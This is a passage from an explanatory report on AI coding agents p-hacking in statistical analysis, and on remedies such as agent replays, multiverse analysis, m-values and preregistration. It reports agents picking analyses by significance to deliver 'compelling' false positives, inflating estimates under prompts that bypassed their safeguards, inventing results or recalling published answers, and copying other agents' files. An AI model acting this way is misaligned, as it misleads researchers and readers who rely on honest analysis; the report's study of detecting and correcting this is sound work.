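A larger study, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026), ran 640 sessions on four published null results to test whether pressure could make agents abandon them. Miao and colleagues, who summarise it together with *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), report that ordinary requests and requests that favoured one direction shifted the estimates only modestly, but explicit prompts that bypassed the agents' safeguards led them to inflate their estimates much as a p-hacker would.

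That looks more reassuring than the null-data experiments, in which a polite request for a compelling finding was enough to produce a false positive. However, the tasks differ, because a published null result addresses a question that someone has already chosen. The simulated trial has 18 outcomes, any number of subgroups and no main question, so an agent can report a false positive without shifting any single estimate very far.

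### Why a model refuses in one task and selects in another

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the clearest example of an agent behaving differently across tests. It ignored significance in the minimum-wage data and its persona in the immigration data, but reported a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials. This difference could have several causes.

One possible reason is the wording of the requests. The minimum-wage request asked for the most "statistically compelling" finding, which openly describes picking results by significance, and a model trained to object to p-hacking can recognise that. The simulated-trial request asked for a "compelling, defensible" finding and invited the agent to compare outcomes and groups, which many people would see as ordinary exploratory work. If the wording is the reason, users get less protection against p-hacking when their request sounds harmless.

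The task may matter more than the wording. In a study of minimum wages and employment, the outcome is obvious, and Sonnet could use a standard analysis without looking at the p-values. An agent that must name one finding from a trial with nine outcomes, each measured twice, has no such default and has to rank them somehow. Luna's behaviour partly supports this, since even Luna often kept its usual measure of employment when another would have given a lower p-value.

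Sonnet might also have remembered the answer. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its minimum-wage sessions, whereas Sol never did. The researchers therefore disguised the data by changing the names, scales and dates. The disguise was imperfect, since Sonnet still named the study in 10.6% of the disguised sessions. Its choice of analysis became less consistent, but Sonnet was still about as likely to return to its original analysis when the result was unfavourable (77.2%) as when it was favourable (77.7%), so memory probably isn't the main reason for this behaviour.

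No experiment has yet varied the wording and the task separately, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Either way, a model's refusal in one setting is poor evidence that it will behave well in another. A laboratory that plans to use an agent for open-ended exploration therefore learns little from seeing it refuse a crude request for significant results.

### Are agents worse than people?

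Nobody has given human analysts the simulated trials, so their false-positive rates can't be compared directly with those of agents. The closest human figure comes from a simulation in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn calculated that a psychologist with four common kinds of freedom, such as choosing between two outcomes and adding more participants, could get a significant result 61% of the time when no effect existed. That figure shows how often a determined person could get a false positive, whereas the agents' rates show how often they did when asked for something compelling.

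The immigration question allows a closer comparison between agents and people because human teams analysed it too. With neutral prompts, agents declared the hypothesis supported about as often as human teams did. Eight of 72 human teams reached that conclusion, compared with two of 20 runs for Claude Code and three of 20 for Codex.

Sonnet 4.6 agents assigned different beliefs differed less in effect size than human teams with different beliefs, but much more in significance. Miao and colleagues put the gap in z-statistics at −5.7 for agents and −0.6 for human teams. Gunsilius and colleagues read the agents' gap as −4.2 from one of that paper's figures, which would still be seven times the human gap. The gap in significance is likely larger for agents because each had to fit 100 models, which gave it many more chances to find one that was both favourable and precise. The human gap isn't purely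 an effect of belief, because the teams chose their own beliefs and people with different views may also differ in training and methods.

Agents have one clear disadvantage compared with a group of people. Seventy separate teams each have their own habits, so a bad habit in one team affects only one result. But if thousands of researchers give the same model similar requests, the way it chooses among analyses affects all of their papers.

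Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate on null data, and Luna, the weakest of the three GPT models in these experiments, had the highest. Four models from two companies are too few to establish whether better models select less, and Sol, though stronger than Luna, still reported false positives 88% of the time. None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini model, so the error rates of the newest agents are unknown.

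## Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

An agent may select by significance in one task and not in the next, so an average error rate is of little use for judging a particular result. The reader needs to know how much the agent's choice of that analysis depended on the resulting p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues measure this directly by resetting the agent, giving it the same request with different data, and checking whether it chooses the same analysis again. The method is a form of conditional selective inference, so the corrected p-value should keep its stated error rate among the datasets that lead the agent to report the same analysis.

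### A case small enough to solve exactly

Suppose an agent can report analysis A or analysis B, and reports A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value. It then reports A 98% of the time when p is 0.02 and 10% of the time when p is 0.9. An agent behaves this way if it runs two independent tests of true null hypotheses and reports the one with the lower p-value, because B's p-value is above p with probability 1 − p.

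When A's null hypothesis is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 2,000 out of 40,000 datasets have a p-value of at most 0.05. The agent reports A in 97.5% of those 2,000, or 1,950, and in half of all the datasets, or 20,000. So 9.75% of its reports of A are false positives. The analyst who tested whichever sex had the larger employment gap had the same error rate, for the same reason.

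The correction replaces p with the share of A reports that would have a p-value at least as low if there were no effect. Here that share is 2p − p², so a reported 0.05 becomes 0.0975, and the agent needs a reported p-value of about 0.025 to claim significance at 5%.

### The general correction

For a real agent nobody knows the selection rule, but the same reasoning works. Let u be the reported p-value and let q be the reported analysis. By Bayes' rule,

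Pr(p ≤ u | agent reports q) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(agent reports q | p ≤ u) / Pr(agent reports q).

If q's null hypothesis is true and its test is sound, Pr(p ≤ u) is u. The remaining ratio is the selection multiplier, λ(u), which is how often the agent reports q when p is no larger than its original value, u, divided by how often it reports q overall. The corrected p-value is u × λ(u). If the result doesn't affect whether the agent reports q, λ(u) is 1 and the p-value doesn't change.

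The multiplier depends on just two reselection rates. Call them a1, the rate on datasets where q's p-value is at most u, and a0, the rate on all other datasets. Under the null hypothesis, a share u of datasets is in the favourable group, so the agent reports q overall with probability u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0, and

corrected p = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0).

In the toy case with u = 0.05, a1 is 0.975 and a0 is 0.475, which gives 0.0975 again.

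*Selective inference is easier with p-values* provides the underlying theory for cases where the analyst knows the selection rule. It treats the chance of selection as a curve over p-values from 0 to 1. The corrected p-value is the area under the curve to the left of the reported p-value, divided by the total area. Gunsilius and colleagues don't know the curve, but to correct a single reported p-value they need only the area on each side of that value, which they can get from two averages.

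Averaging also avoids the very wide intervals that other conditional methods give when the runner-up is close. If the two p-values in the toy case are 0.010 and 0.012, a correction that holds the runner-up fixed divides the first by the second and returns 0.83, while the averaged correction returns 0.02. But dividing by the runner-up is valid whatever B's true effect is, while the averaged correction depends on how B's p-value usually behaves, which the replays must estimate from the data.

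### How the replays work

Luna's analysis of the Card–Krueger minimum-wage data shows the procedure in practice:

1. The researcher runs the agent once on all 410 restaurants and keeps its report and its code. Luna reported a p-value of 0.0252.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of 150 restaurants, with no restaurant appearing twice in the same subsample.
3. The saved code runs on each subsample. If it returns a p-value of at most 0.0252, the subsample is favourable.
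4. A fresh agent analyses each subsample, starting from the original request and a clean copy of the original folder.
5. When the agent has finished, it writes down the statistical model and null hypothesis it used. It or a reviewer then compares this description with the original one.
6. The researcher counts the matches in each group and puts the two rates into the formula.

The agent chose its original analysis again in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples and 133 of 1,850 others, so a1 is 0.126 and a0 is 0.072. The corrected p-value is

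0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043,

and the multiplier is 1.72. The formula weights the two rates by the shares the groups would have if the minimum wage had no effect. It therefore doesn't matter that the researcher replayed far more favourable subsamples than chance would supply.

Since the match counts come from a limited number of replays, 0.043 is an estimate. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.052. Gunsilius and colleagues call a result significant only if this bound is below 0.05, so the minimum-wage finding narrowly misses significance. The two stronger GPT models in the same experiment had corrected p-values of 0.051 and 0.053. The p-value for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't select, stayed at 0.041.

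A finding can remain significant after correction. The replays raised the p-value of Luna's immigration result from 0.0123 to 0.030, with an upper bound still under 0.05.

Details of the procedure matter because an agent can react to anything in its folder. Drawing with replacement, as the bootstrap does, would put some people in a dataset twice, and an agent might notice the duplicates and change its analysis. With 200 draws from 2,000 people, the chance of no duplicates is about one in 30,000. The researchers also had to update the sample sizes in the codebook, because agents in early trials noticed the numbers didn't match and spent time trying to reconcile them.

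Running the saved code takes very little time, but in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis. The researchers therefore sort thousands of subsamples into groups first and run agent sessions only on the ones they need. They use a small pilot to decide how many sessions each group should get, then discard its results so that they don't affect the estimate. Allocating sessions this way reduced the number required by a factor of three to five.

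### Tests where the answer is known

Gunsilius and colleagues first replaced the agent with a simple program whose selection rule they knew. The program tested six unrelated outcomes and reported the lowest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without correction, testing the reported outcome at the 5% level has an error rate of 22%. The corrected test's error rate was 4.2% with 100 replays per group and 6.0% with 1,000. The corrected test agreed with the exact answer in at least 96% of datasets, even with 25 replays per group.

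They also gave Luna a menu of 108 immigration regressions and told it which selection rule to follow. When the rule was to report one named regression regardless of the result, the replays left the p-value at 0.026. A second rule was to report that regression if its estimate was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the alternative with the most negative estimate. Under this rule, the replays raised the p-value to 0.366, against an exact value of 0.350. So the replays recover a selection rule well when the rule is simple and the menu is short.

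The harder test gave agents an open-ended request. The table covers the simulated employment trial and the three real studies with a shuffled or invented treatment. Each analysis had 240 replays, except those in the first row, which had 640.

| Data | Agent's p-value significant | Replay test significant | Pre-specified test significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effects | 98.0% | 5.1% | – |
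| Real studies, placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | – |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

These are large improvements, but the two false-positive rates are estimated from five rejections in 99 datasets and six in 102. The true rate in the simulated trial could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

The rates are also low partly because the researchers counted a result as not significant when the formula could not be applied. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effects, where none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis. Where the agent did choose its analysis again in both groups, the median multiplier was 19, so a result with that multiplier needs an original p-value below about 0.0026 to stay significant. That is almost the same threshold as a Bonferroni correction for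 18 outcomes.

The replay test loses considerable power for the smaller effect, partly because of the agent's choice of outcome. Running the agents' saved code on new trials of the same size would find that effect 67.9% of the time, which is a rough ceiling for any correction. The replay test finds it 49.5% of the time, somewhat better than the 42% for a test of employment alone with the 18-outcome Bonferroni correction, though the agents had an advantage because the programme also affected three related outcomes.

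In the 13 trials where Luna picked an outcome that the programme hadn't affected, the replay test caught the mistake every time.

### What the correction assumes

Replaying the agent corrects its p-value only if the researcher wrote the request before seeing the data and didn't change it. Much ordinary use doesn't meet this condition. If a researcher reads the first report, asks the agent to look at women separately and publishes that answer, the researcher has done part of the selecting, and a replay from the original request won't reproduce it. Running the agent five times and correcting only the most interesting report causes the same problem.

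**The agent's code is right and its description of the analysis is true.** Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". It seems safe in their simulations, since Luna's programs had close to the right error rate on fresh data. It is less safe for longer projects. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that an AI checker found severe errors in 842 of 1,000 papers written by agents. Such checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best one detected 99% of errors in its main benchmark in July 2026, compared with around 30% for the best models eighteen months earlier. A researcher can therefore have an AI check the original code before paying for the replays.

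An advantage of the method is that it doesn't need the agent to explain its reasons. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) reports that agents did well on a coding test for research assistants but left unclear why they made their analytical decisions.

**The matching is accurate.** Missed matches do little harm if they are equally common in both groups, because a1 and a0 then shrink by the same proportion. False matches are more dangerous. In the simulated trials, agents chose the original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. At those rates, a p-value of 0.01 rises to about 0.25. If the reviewer wrongly added one match per 100 replays in each group, the same p-value would rise only to 0.08. A stronger model judged the matches for the minimum-wage data and left 15 of 3,000 unresolved.

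The comparison also does not account for how the agent calculated its standard errors. An agent that switches formulas to get a lower p-value still counts as having chosen the same analysis, so the correction misses that form of p-hacking. In the simulated trials, the codebook prevented this by specifying the formula.

**The method requires the agent to choose the analysis often enough for the replays to find it again.** A narrow request makes this more likely, so the method works worst for the most open-ended requests. With a request like "find me something interesting", hundreds of replays may produce hundreds of different analyses, leaving the researcher with no correction.

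**The units are independent.** The researcher must be able to draw people, or whole clusters of people, as separate units. For the immigration data, each subsample contained every respondent from 16 of the 46 countries. The theory doesn't cover time series or spatial data. The minimum-wage analysis treats restaurants as independent, but a recession in Pennsylvania would affect all the restaurants there together. Replaying the agent can't correct for that dependence.

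The hardest assumption to check is that the agent selects in much the same way on small samples as on the full one. In the proof, the subsamples' share of the data shrinks toward zero as the data grow, but in practice the subsamples contained 10% of the people in the simulated trials and 37% of the restaurants.

One concern is that every subsample comes from data that already led the agent to choose q. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this changes any selection rate by at most

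√((m / 2n) × log(1/ρ)),

where m is the size of the subsample, n is the size of the full dataset, and ρ is the chance that the agent chooses q. With a tenth of the data and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.34, or 34 percentage points. That is no reassurance about a reselection rate of 10%, so at realistic sample sizes the evidence for the method comes mainly from the simulations.

Another concern is that real effects are harder to detect in small samples. Suppose an agent tests two independent outcomes, debt and earnings, and always reports the more significant one. The programme doesn't affect debt, but its effect on earnings has an expected t-statistic of 3 in a sample of 2,000 people. The agent will report debt in only about 3% of such trials, mostly when the debt result looks strong by chance. A p-value of 0.01 for debt should therefore be corrected to about 0.14.

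In a subsample of 200 people, the expected t-statistic for earnings is only 0.95. The agent now reports debt 38% of the time, often with an unremarkable result, so the replays raise the p-value from 0.01 to only 0.026. The false finding remains significant, and running more replays would only estimate the wrong correction more precisely.

The method's basic guarantee is therefore only pointwise, like those that Leeb and Pötscher criticised. To get a uniform guarantee, Gunsilius and colleagues must also assume that the multiplier in the subsamples is never much smaller than the one in the full data, whatever the other effects are. They consider this plausible when the features that influence the agent are clearly present or clearly absent, but nobody can verify that from a single dataset. The replay test caught 13 wrong outcomes in trials that contained real competing effects, which is encouraging,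 but 13 is a small number.

The upper bound accounts only for the limited number of replays, not for any of these errors. With a fixed number of replays, rejecting whenever the 95% upper bound is below 0.05 guarantees an error rate of at most 10%, and the rate approaches 5% only as the number of replays grows. A researcher who keeps adding replays until the bound drops below 0.05 loses that guarantee.

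Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 a session for a different model and task. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400 and 3,000 about $5,000, which is cheap compared with a field trial but expensive compared with the original analysis. The researcher gets a corrected p-value for one hypothesis, but the estimate is still exaggerated by the selection. Gunsilius and colleagues say one could construct a corrected confidence interval by testing many possible effect sizes, which would take more computing, but they haven't done so.

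### Why the agents' own corrections are not enough

Most of the agents in these experiments corrected for multiple tests without being asked, but their corrections don't replace the replays. The null-data experiments showed that the corrected values rarely appeared at the start of the report, and moving them there wouldn't be enough.

The agents corrected only for the tests they happened to run, not for a family of tests fixed in advance. In its original analysis of the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications, and a Holm correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples of the same data, and from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs on the full data with shuffled state labels.

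Between 25% and 36% of Sol's replays chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, so the list was too short to be a valid family. Correcting for just those 26 would already make the finding non-significant. The replays produced 129 distinct analyses, and correcting for even 38 would raise the p-value to 1. The replay correction gives 0.053 because it adjusts only for how much Sol's choice of this analysis depended on the data.

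Even when the family of outcomes is complete and fixed in advance, a Bonferroni correction controls the error rate across all trials, not the rate among trials where the agent reports a given outcome. Suppose an agent reports employment unless one of 17 other outcomes has a p-value of 0.001 or less. If the programme does nothing, the agent will switch to another outcome in under 2% of trials. When it switches, the corrected p-value is at most 18 × 0.001, or 0.018, so every such report is a false positive at the 5% level. The overall error rate is still below 5% because these reports are rare. The correction is also too strict for employment, because it multiplies the p-value by 18 even though the agent reports employment by default and rarely switches.

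The choice of guarantee is partly a matter of judgement. Neufeld and colleagues favour the conditional guarantee but accept that it can be so strict that it leaves almost no power, in which case the overall guarantee may be a more realistic goal.

Gunsilius and colleagues compared the two approaches on 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment. Sol had reported the same analysis in all of them, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and for none in the other nine. Its verdicts kept 30 of the 49 true findings, while a conditional correction kept 39. That correction came from fresh simulations with no effects, which a researcher with real data can't produce, so the comparison doesn't test the replays. It does show how arbitrary the agent's corrections were. The nine findings that only the conditional correction kept all had original p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, yet three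 others in that range survived in Sol's reports because Sol hadn't corrected them.

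## Running many defensible analyses instead of one

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible specification on the same data and reports the whole distribution of results, whereas replaying an agent repeats the same analysis on different data. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2016. In 2020 Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published a similar method, the specification curve, which adds a standard graph and a significance test for the whole set. Both methods extend Leamer's idea of showing how an estimate changes with the controls.

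### How to build a multiverse

Take the lottery trial of the training programme and the question of whether training raises employment after a year. The question leaves several choices open:

- what counts as employed (any paid work, or at least 15 hours a week)
- how to treat people who skipped the follow-up (leave them out, give similar people more weight, or count them as jobless)
- which controls to include (none, a short list, or everything recorded before the programme)
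- which model to fit (linear or logistic)

These combine into 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues keep a specification only if it tests the same claim as the others, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) later turned these conditions into a checklist for agents. Counting people who skipped the follow-up as jobless isn't valid if more of them were in the comparison group, so the analyst drops that option and 24 specifications remain.

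The specification curve plots the 24 estimates from lowest to highest, with their confidence intervals. A grid underneath shows which choices produced each one, so a reader might notice that every estimate above six points uses the 15-hour definition.

All 24 specifications use the same people, so one lucky draw can make 20 of them significant together. Counting the significant results would therefore be a poor test of the whole set. The joint test allows for this overlap. In the lottery trial, the analyst shuffles the programme labels at random to remove any effect, reruns all 24 specifications and records the median estimate. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose median is at least as far from zero as the real one.

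White's Reality Check handles overlapping forecasts in much the same way, but it tests the best result, while this version tests the median. The median doesn't depend on which of the 24 results the author prefers, so picking a favourite can't affect the p-value. However, the analyst must fix the list of specifications before seeing any results, because discarding the eight least convenient ones afterwards would be p-hacking.

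### Many teams, one dataset

One analyst's multiverse contains only the alternatives that analyst thought of. Many-analyst studies avoid this limitation by giving the same data and question to many teams. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the immigration question later used in the persona experiment, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

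Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses on the same trading data. They called the spread between teams' estimates "nonstandard errors" and found it was about as large as ordinary standard errors. If the two are equal and independent, the total uncertainty is about 1.4 times what any one team reports. Few fields could run a study like this, which took 343 researchers and roughly 27 person-years of work.

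### Agents in place of the teams

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents as the analysts. They gave each agent a hypothesis, the exact quantity to estimate and one of three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI coding tools, or American election surveys. They used four models from 2025 and five prompts, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking.

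In pilot runs, some agents invented their results and others recalled the published answer instead of analysing the data. A separate AI auditor therefore read the full log of every run and passed 3,303 of 4,946. The runs that passed still contradicted one another. In the election data, which the agents used to study television news and political views, estimates ranged from negative to positive. All the agents were estimating the same quantity, so the disagreement came from choices such as the controls, the standard errors and which election years to combine.

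The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the p-hacking prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the p-hacking prompt and 21% under the sceptical one. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The spread of results therefore depends on the agents' instructions as well as the data, which matters for any method that uses the spread as a benchmark.

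Even a careful list of choices can be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from these runs fell outside the fixed categories Bertran and colleagues had used to describe the analyses. It also gives an example in which a decision outside those categories changed the conclusion.

The same set-up can test how much a result depends on details that a published method leaves out. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the red-card study and let them choose the undocumented details. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so those choices had little effect in this case.

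### What 150 agents disagreed about

Gao and Xiao repeated Menkveld's design with 150 agents, 100 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The exercise cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

Much of the disagreement came from a few choices. On trading volume, agents that counted dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Every estimate was statistically significant. Both answers are right, because the fund's share price rose steeply over the decade. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance between agents. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25 points. An average of the two groups would measure neither dollar volume nor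 share volume, so a report should give both figures and explain the difference.

Volume was the extreme case. For the other five hypotheses, the most important choice explained between 14% and 88% of the variance.

Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of getting the agents' estimates to agree. In the first, two AI reviewers commented on each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis, and slightly more estimates moved away from the median than towards it.

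Next, the agents read the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that then used the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%. But 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had taught the agents which measure was better, both groups should have switched to the same one. Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation, so agreement among agents that have read one another's work is weak evidence. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents had found and copied other agents' files.

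The agents also used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes, which 58% of the human teams did. The instructions asked for an average yearly change, which may have encouraged trend lines.

The choice of AI model matters too. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one kind of measure and all the Opus agents chose another. When 35 agents using OpenAI models did the same task, 34 measured volume in shares, and the spread for volume shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. A researcher who used only those agents would conclude that volume had clearly fallen and that the choice of analysis hardly mattered.

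### A multiverse for ten published papers

Most of the 150 agents rediscovered the same few choices, so Gao and Xiao built a cheaper system that lists the choices once:

1. One agent reproduces the published estimate from the paper's own data and code.
2. Another lists every choice a competent researcher might make, which came to between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. An agent that didn't write the list grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also fixes the method for calculating p-values before anyone has an estimate.
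4. Another agent writes the code that runs the chosen combinations.
5. A reviewer checks the code, and no one reads the results until the serious errors are gone.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, running 1,755 specifications in total at a median cost of $56 per paper. The system reproduced every paper's main estimate. They count a conclusion as surviving in a specification if the estimate has the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. The table shows six of the ten papers.

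| Paper | Has published sign | Conclusion survives | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | Holds across most choices |
| J | 93% | 47% | Significant, but fails a placebo test |
| A | 100% | 30% | Depends on how the outcome is defined |
| C | 95% | 3% | Standard errors ignore how treatment was assigned |
| E | 22% | 0% | Published effect relies on already-treated units as controls |
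| H | 77% | 0% | Depends on the significance test |

Survival therefore ranged from 0 to 78%, though the analyses sometimes all agreed on the sign. Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim about robustness that their own data didn't support. One stated that clustering standard errors at the level of assignment made no difference, but every headline result lost significance when the agents clustered them that way.

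A low survival rate doesn't show that a finding is false. If a real effect has an expected t-statistic of 2, a sound specification finds it significant only about half the time. A high rate can also mislead, because a simple count gives specifications that fail a validity check the same weight as those that pass. In paper J, 91 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of them also found an "effect" on the outcome before the treatment had happened.

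The joint test also involves choices. In paper A, all 216 estimates were positive, and the joint test, which repeated the analyses as if the policy had started on other dates, gave a p-value of 0.035 for the median. An earlier version of the test used dates too close to the real one and gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.12. There was a good reason for the change, but the result was significant only after it. A different AI model, asked to judge the design, rejected the test altogether.

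An OpenAI model that repeated the whole procedure reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. For paper H, no specification survived when the original run compared the estimate with what other random assignments would have produced, but 38% survived when the second run used a bootstrap. The fourth, on paper I, arose because the second model did not include a control for a trend that already differed between the groups. Without that control, the conclusion survived in 46% of specifications instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining lists from several models.

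The ten papers can't show how robust published research is in general, because only five were drawn at random. The researchers picked two deliberately and used the other three while building the system.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues reduce the multiverse to a single number for one reported result. Let A be an analysis drawn at random from a reference distribution Π of acceptable analyses, let T(A) be its result on the actual data, such as a z-statistic, and let t0 be the reported result. The m-value is

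m = 2 × min{Pr(T(A) ≤ t0), Pr(T(A) ≥ t0)}.

If 2% of acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.04. The doubling of the 2% allows for extremes in both directions, as in a two-sided p-value. If the reported analysis is a random draw from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 5% of the time.

Nobody could observe Π when analysts did not share the models they discarded. Miao and colleagues estimate it with Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing and neutral personas, log every model the agents fit, and have an AI reviewer remove those with major errors. The estimated m-value is twice the share of the remaining models whose results are at least as extreme as the reported result, in the same tail.

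For the immigration question, 60 sessions produced about 6,000 specifications, and 4,392 passed the review. The whole set cost about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. In z-statistics, that range was −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could report a significant result in either direction using a method that reviewers would accept.

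They then compared 897 specifications from 42 human teams with this set. If the teams had reported random draws from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the human results with p < 0.05, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. But it may partly reflect ordinary differences in method, because about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried. The 897 specifications also came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual habits could account for much of the excess.

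The estimate is less precise than it would be with 4,392 independent specifications, because they came from 60 sessions in which each agent built on its own earlier models. At m = 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.005 if all the specifications were independent, and about 0.04 if each session amounted to only one independent draw. The actual standard error is somewhere between these values. Miao and colleagues account for the dependence within sessions by resampling whole sessions to calculate their margins of error.

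### What the m-value depends on

The m-value depends on which analyses are in the pool. Suppose a pool contains 4,000 analyses and 40 of them are at least as negative as the reported result. Then m is 0.02, twice their share of the pool. If 1,000 analyses from agents with an extreme anti-immigration persona are added, and 200 of those are that negative, the share rises to 240 in 5,000 and m to about 0.10, though neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed. Gunsilius and colleagues raise this objection, and Miao and colleagues accept that the value depends on the personas, prompts and software.

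Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with GPT-5.4, and the two pools agreed for 93% of the human results on whether m was below 0.05, so the choice between those two models seems to matter little. But the personas are meant to widen the pool, and they no longer steer the newer models that Gunsilius and colleagues tested. A pool built with newer agents could therefore be narrower, which would make the same human result look more extreme.

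The pool also contains many analyses that no one would have chosen to report. Each agent had instructions to vary seven kinds of choice systematically, and it reported only one of its 100 models. Each model that passes the review counts equally, whether excellent or barely acceptable. The review is also uncertain, since the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses that people also judged.

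An unusual analysis may be the right one. In the earlier example, volunteers' motivation affects both how long they train and how much they earn. If the motivation scores were in a separate file that most analysts never open, 990 of 1,000 analyses might leave motivation out, and their estimates would be too high by about 0.2. The ten that include it would probably give the lowest estimates, with m-values of at most 0.02, even though only those ten estimate the effect of training. The reviewers wouldn't necessarily remove the other 990, because their instructions in the immigration study were not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the data would share.

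Adding agents makes this worse if they all make the same omission. If a thousand agents all overlooked the separate file, the wrong answer would look very typical.

The m-value also doesn't account for sampling error, because it holds the data fixed. Suppose the training programme does nothing, but by chance the lottery puts people in the programme group who would have done better anyway. All 24 specifications may then show a gap of about five points. A report of five points would have a high m-value and still be a false positive. A low m-value means that other analyses of the same data give different answers, but we can't infer from it whether the reported effect would appear in new data.

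### The same finding under both methods

Gunsilius and colleagues calculated both measures for Luna's finding that immigration reduces support for helping the unemployed. The finding had a z-statistic of −2.63. For the m-value, they collected 811 analyses from 60 Luna sessions in which the client was described as favouring more immigration, favouring less or being neutral. About 12% of the analyses had a z-statistic of −2.63 or lower, which gives m = 0.23, so the finding is unremarkable by that measure.

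The replays nevertheless showed that Luna had selected it. The selection multiplier was 2.4, which raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.030, so the selection weakened the evidence but did not remove it. This is compatible with the high m-value, because many other analyses gave an equally negative answer and Luna still preferred this one partly for its significance. A high m-value is therefore not evidence that an agent reported its result without selecting it.

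The m-value is even less suitable for an open-ended request, because it can't distinguish a real effect from the most extreme of many null results. In the simulated trials, Luna typically counted 90 tests in its significant reports. If the programme has no effect and Luna reports the most extreme of the 90 results, its m-value against its own log is 2/90, or about 0.02. If the programme really raises employment and nothing else, the true finding is probably also the most extreme of the 90 and gets the same m-value.

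A multiverse works better when the researcher has fixed the outcome, the treatment and the population, so that every specification addresses the same question. Agents from several companies can then suggest choices the researcher would have missed, and the researcher can choose the specifications and the joint test before running any of them. The resulting pool of analyses costs about $100 and can be reused to compute an m-value for every paper on the same question and data, while a set of replays costs several times as much and corrects a single p-value.

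## Preregistration, sealed data and complete logs

Multiverse analysis, Bonferroni corrections and replays all rely on the researcher fixing something before seeing any results, such as a list of specifications, a family of tests or the wording of a request. A reader can't tell from the finished paper whether the researcher did this. In preregistration, the researcher provides dated evidence by depositing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a public registry before collecting the data, and anyone can later compare the plan with the paper.

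### What preregistration has done for human researchers

Medicine adopted preregistration first, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychologists adopted it after a large project repeated published experiments and reported in 2015 that 36% of the replications had statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals.

Registered Reports, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, are a stricter form of preregistration. Reviewers judge the plan before the data exist, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, so the authors gain little by finding a significant result.

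Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of topic, since many Registered Reports were replications. But 96% is too high to be an unbiased success rate, because even if every hypothesis were true and every test had 80% power, only 80% of the tests would support the hypothesis.

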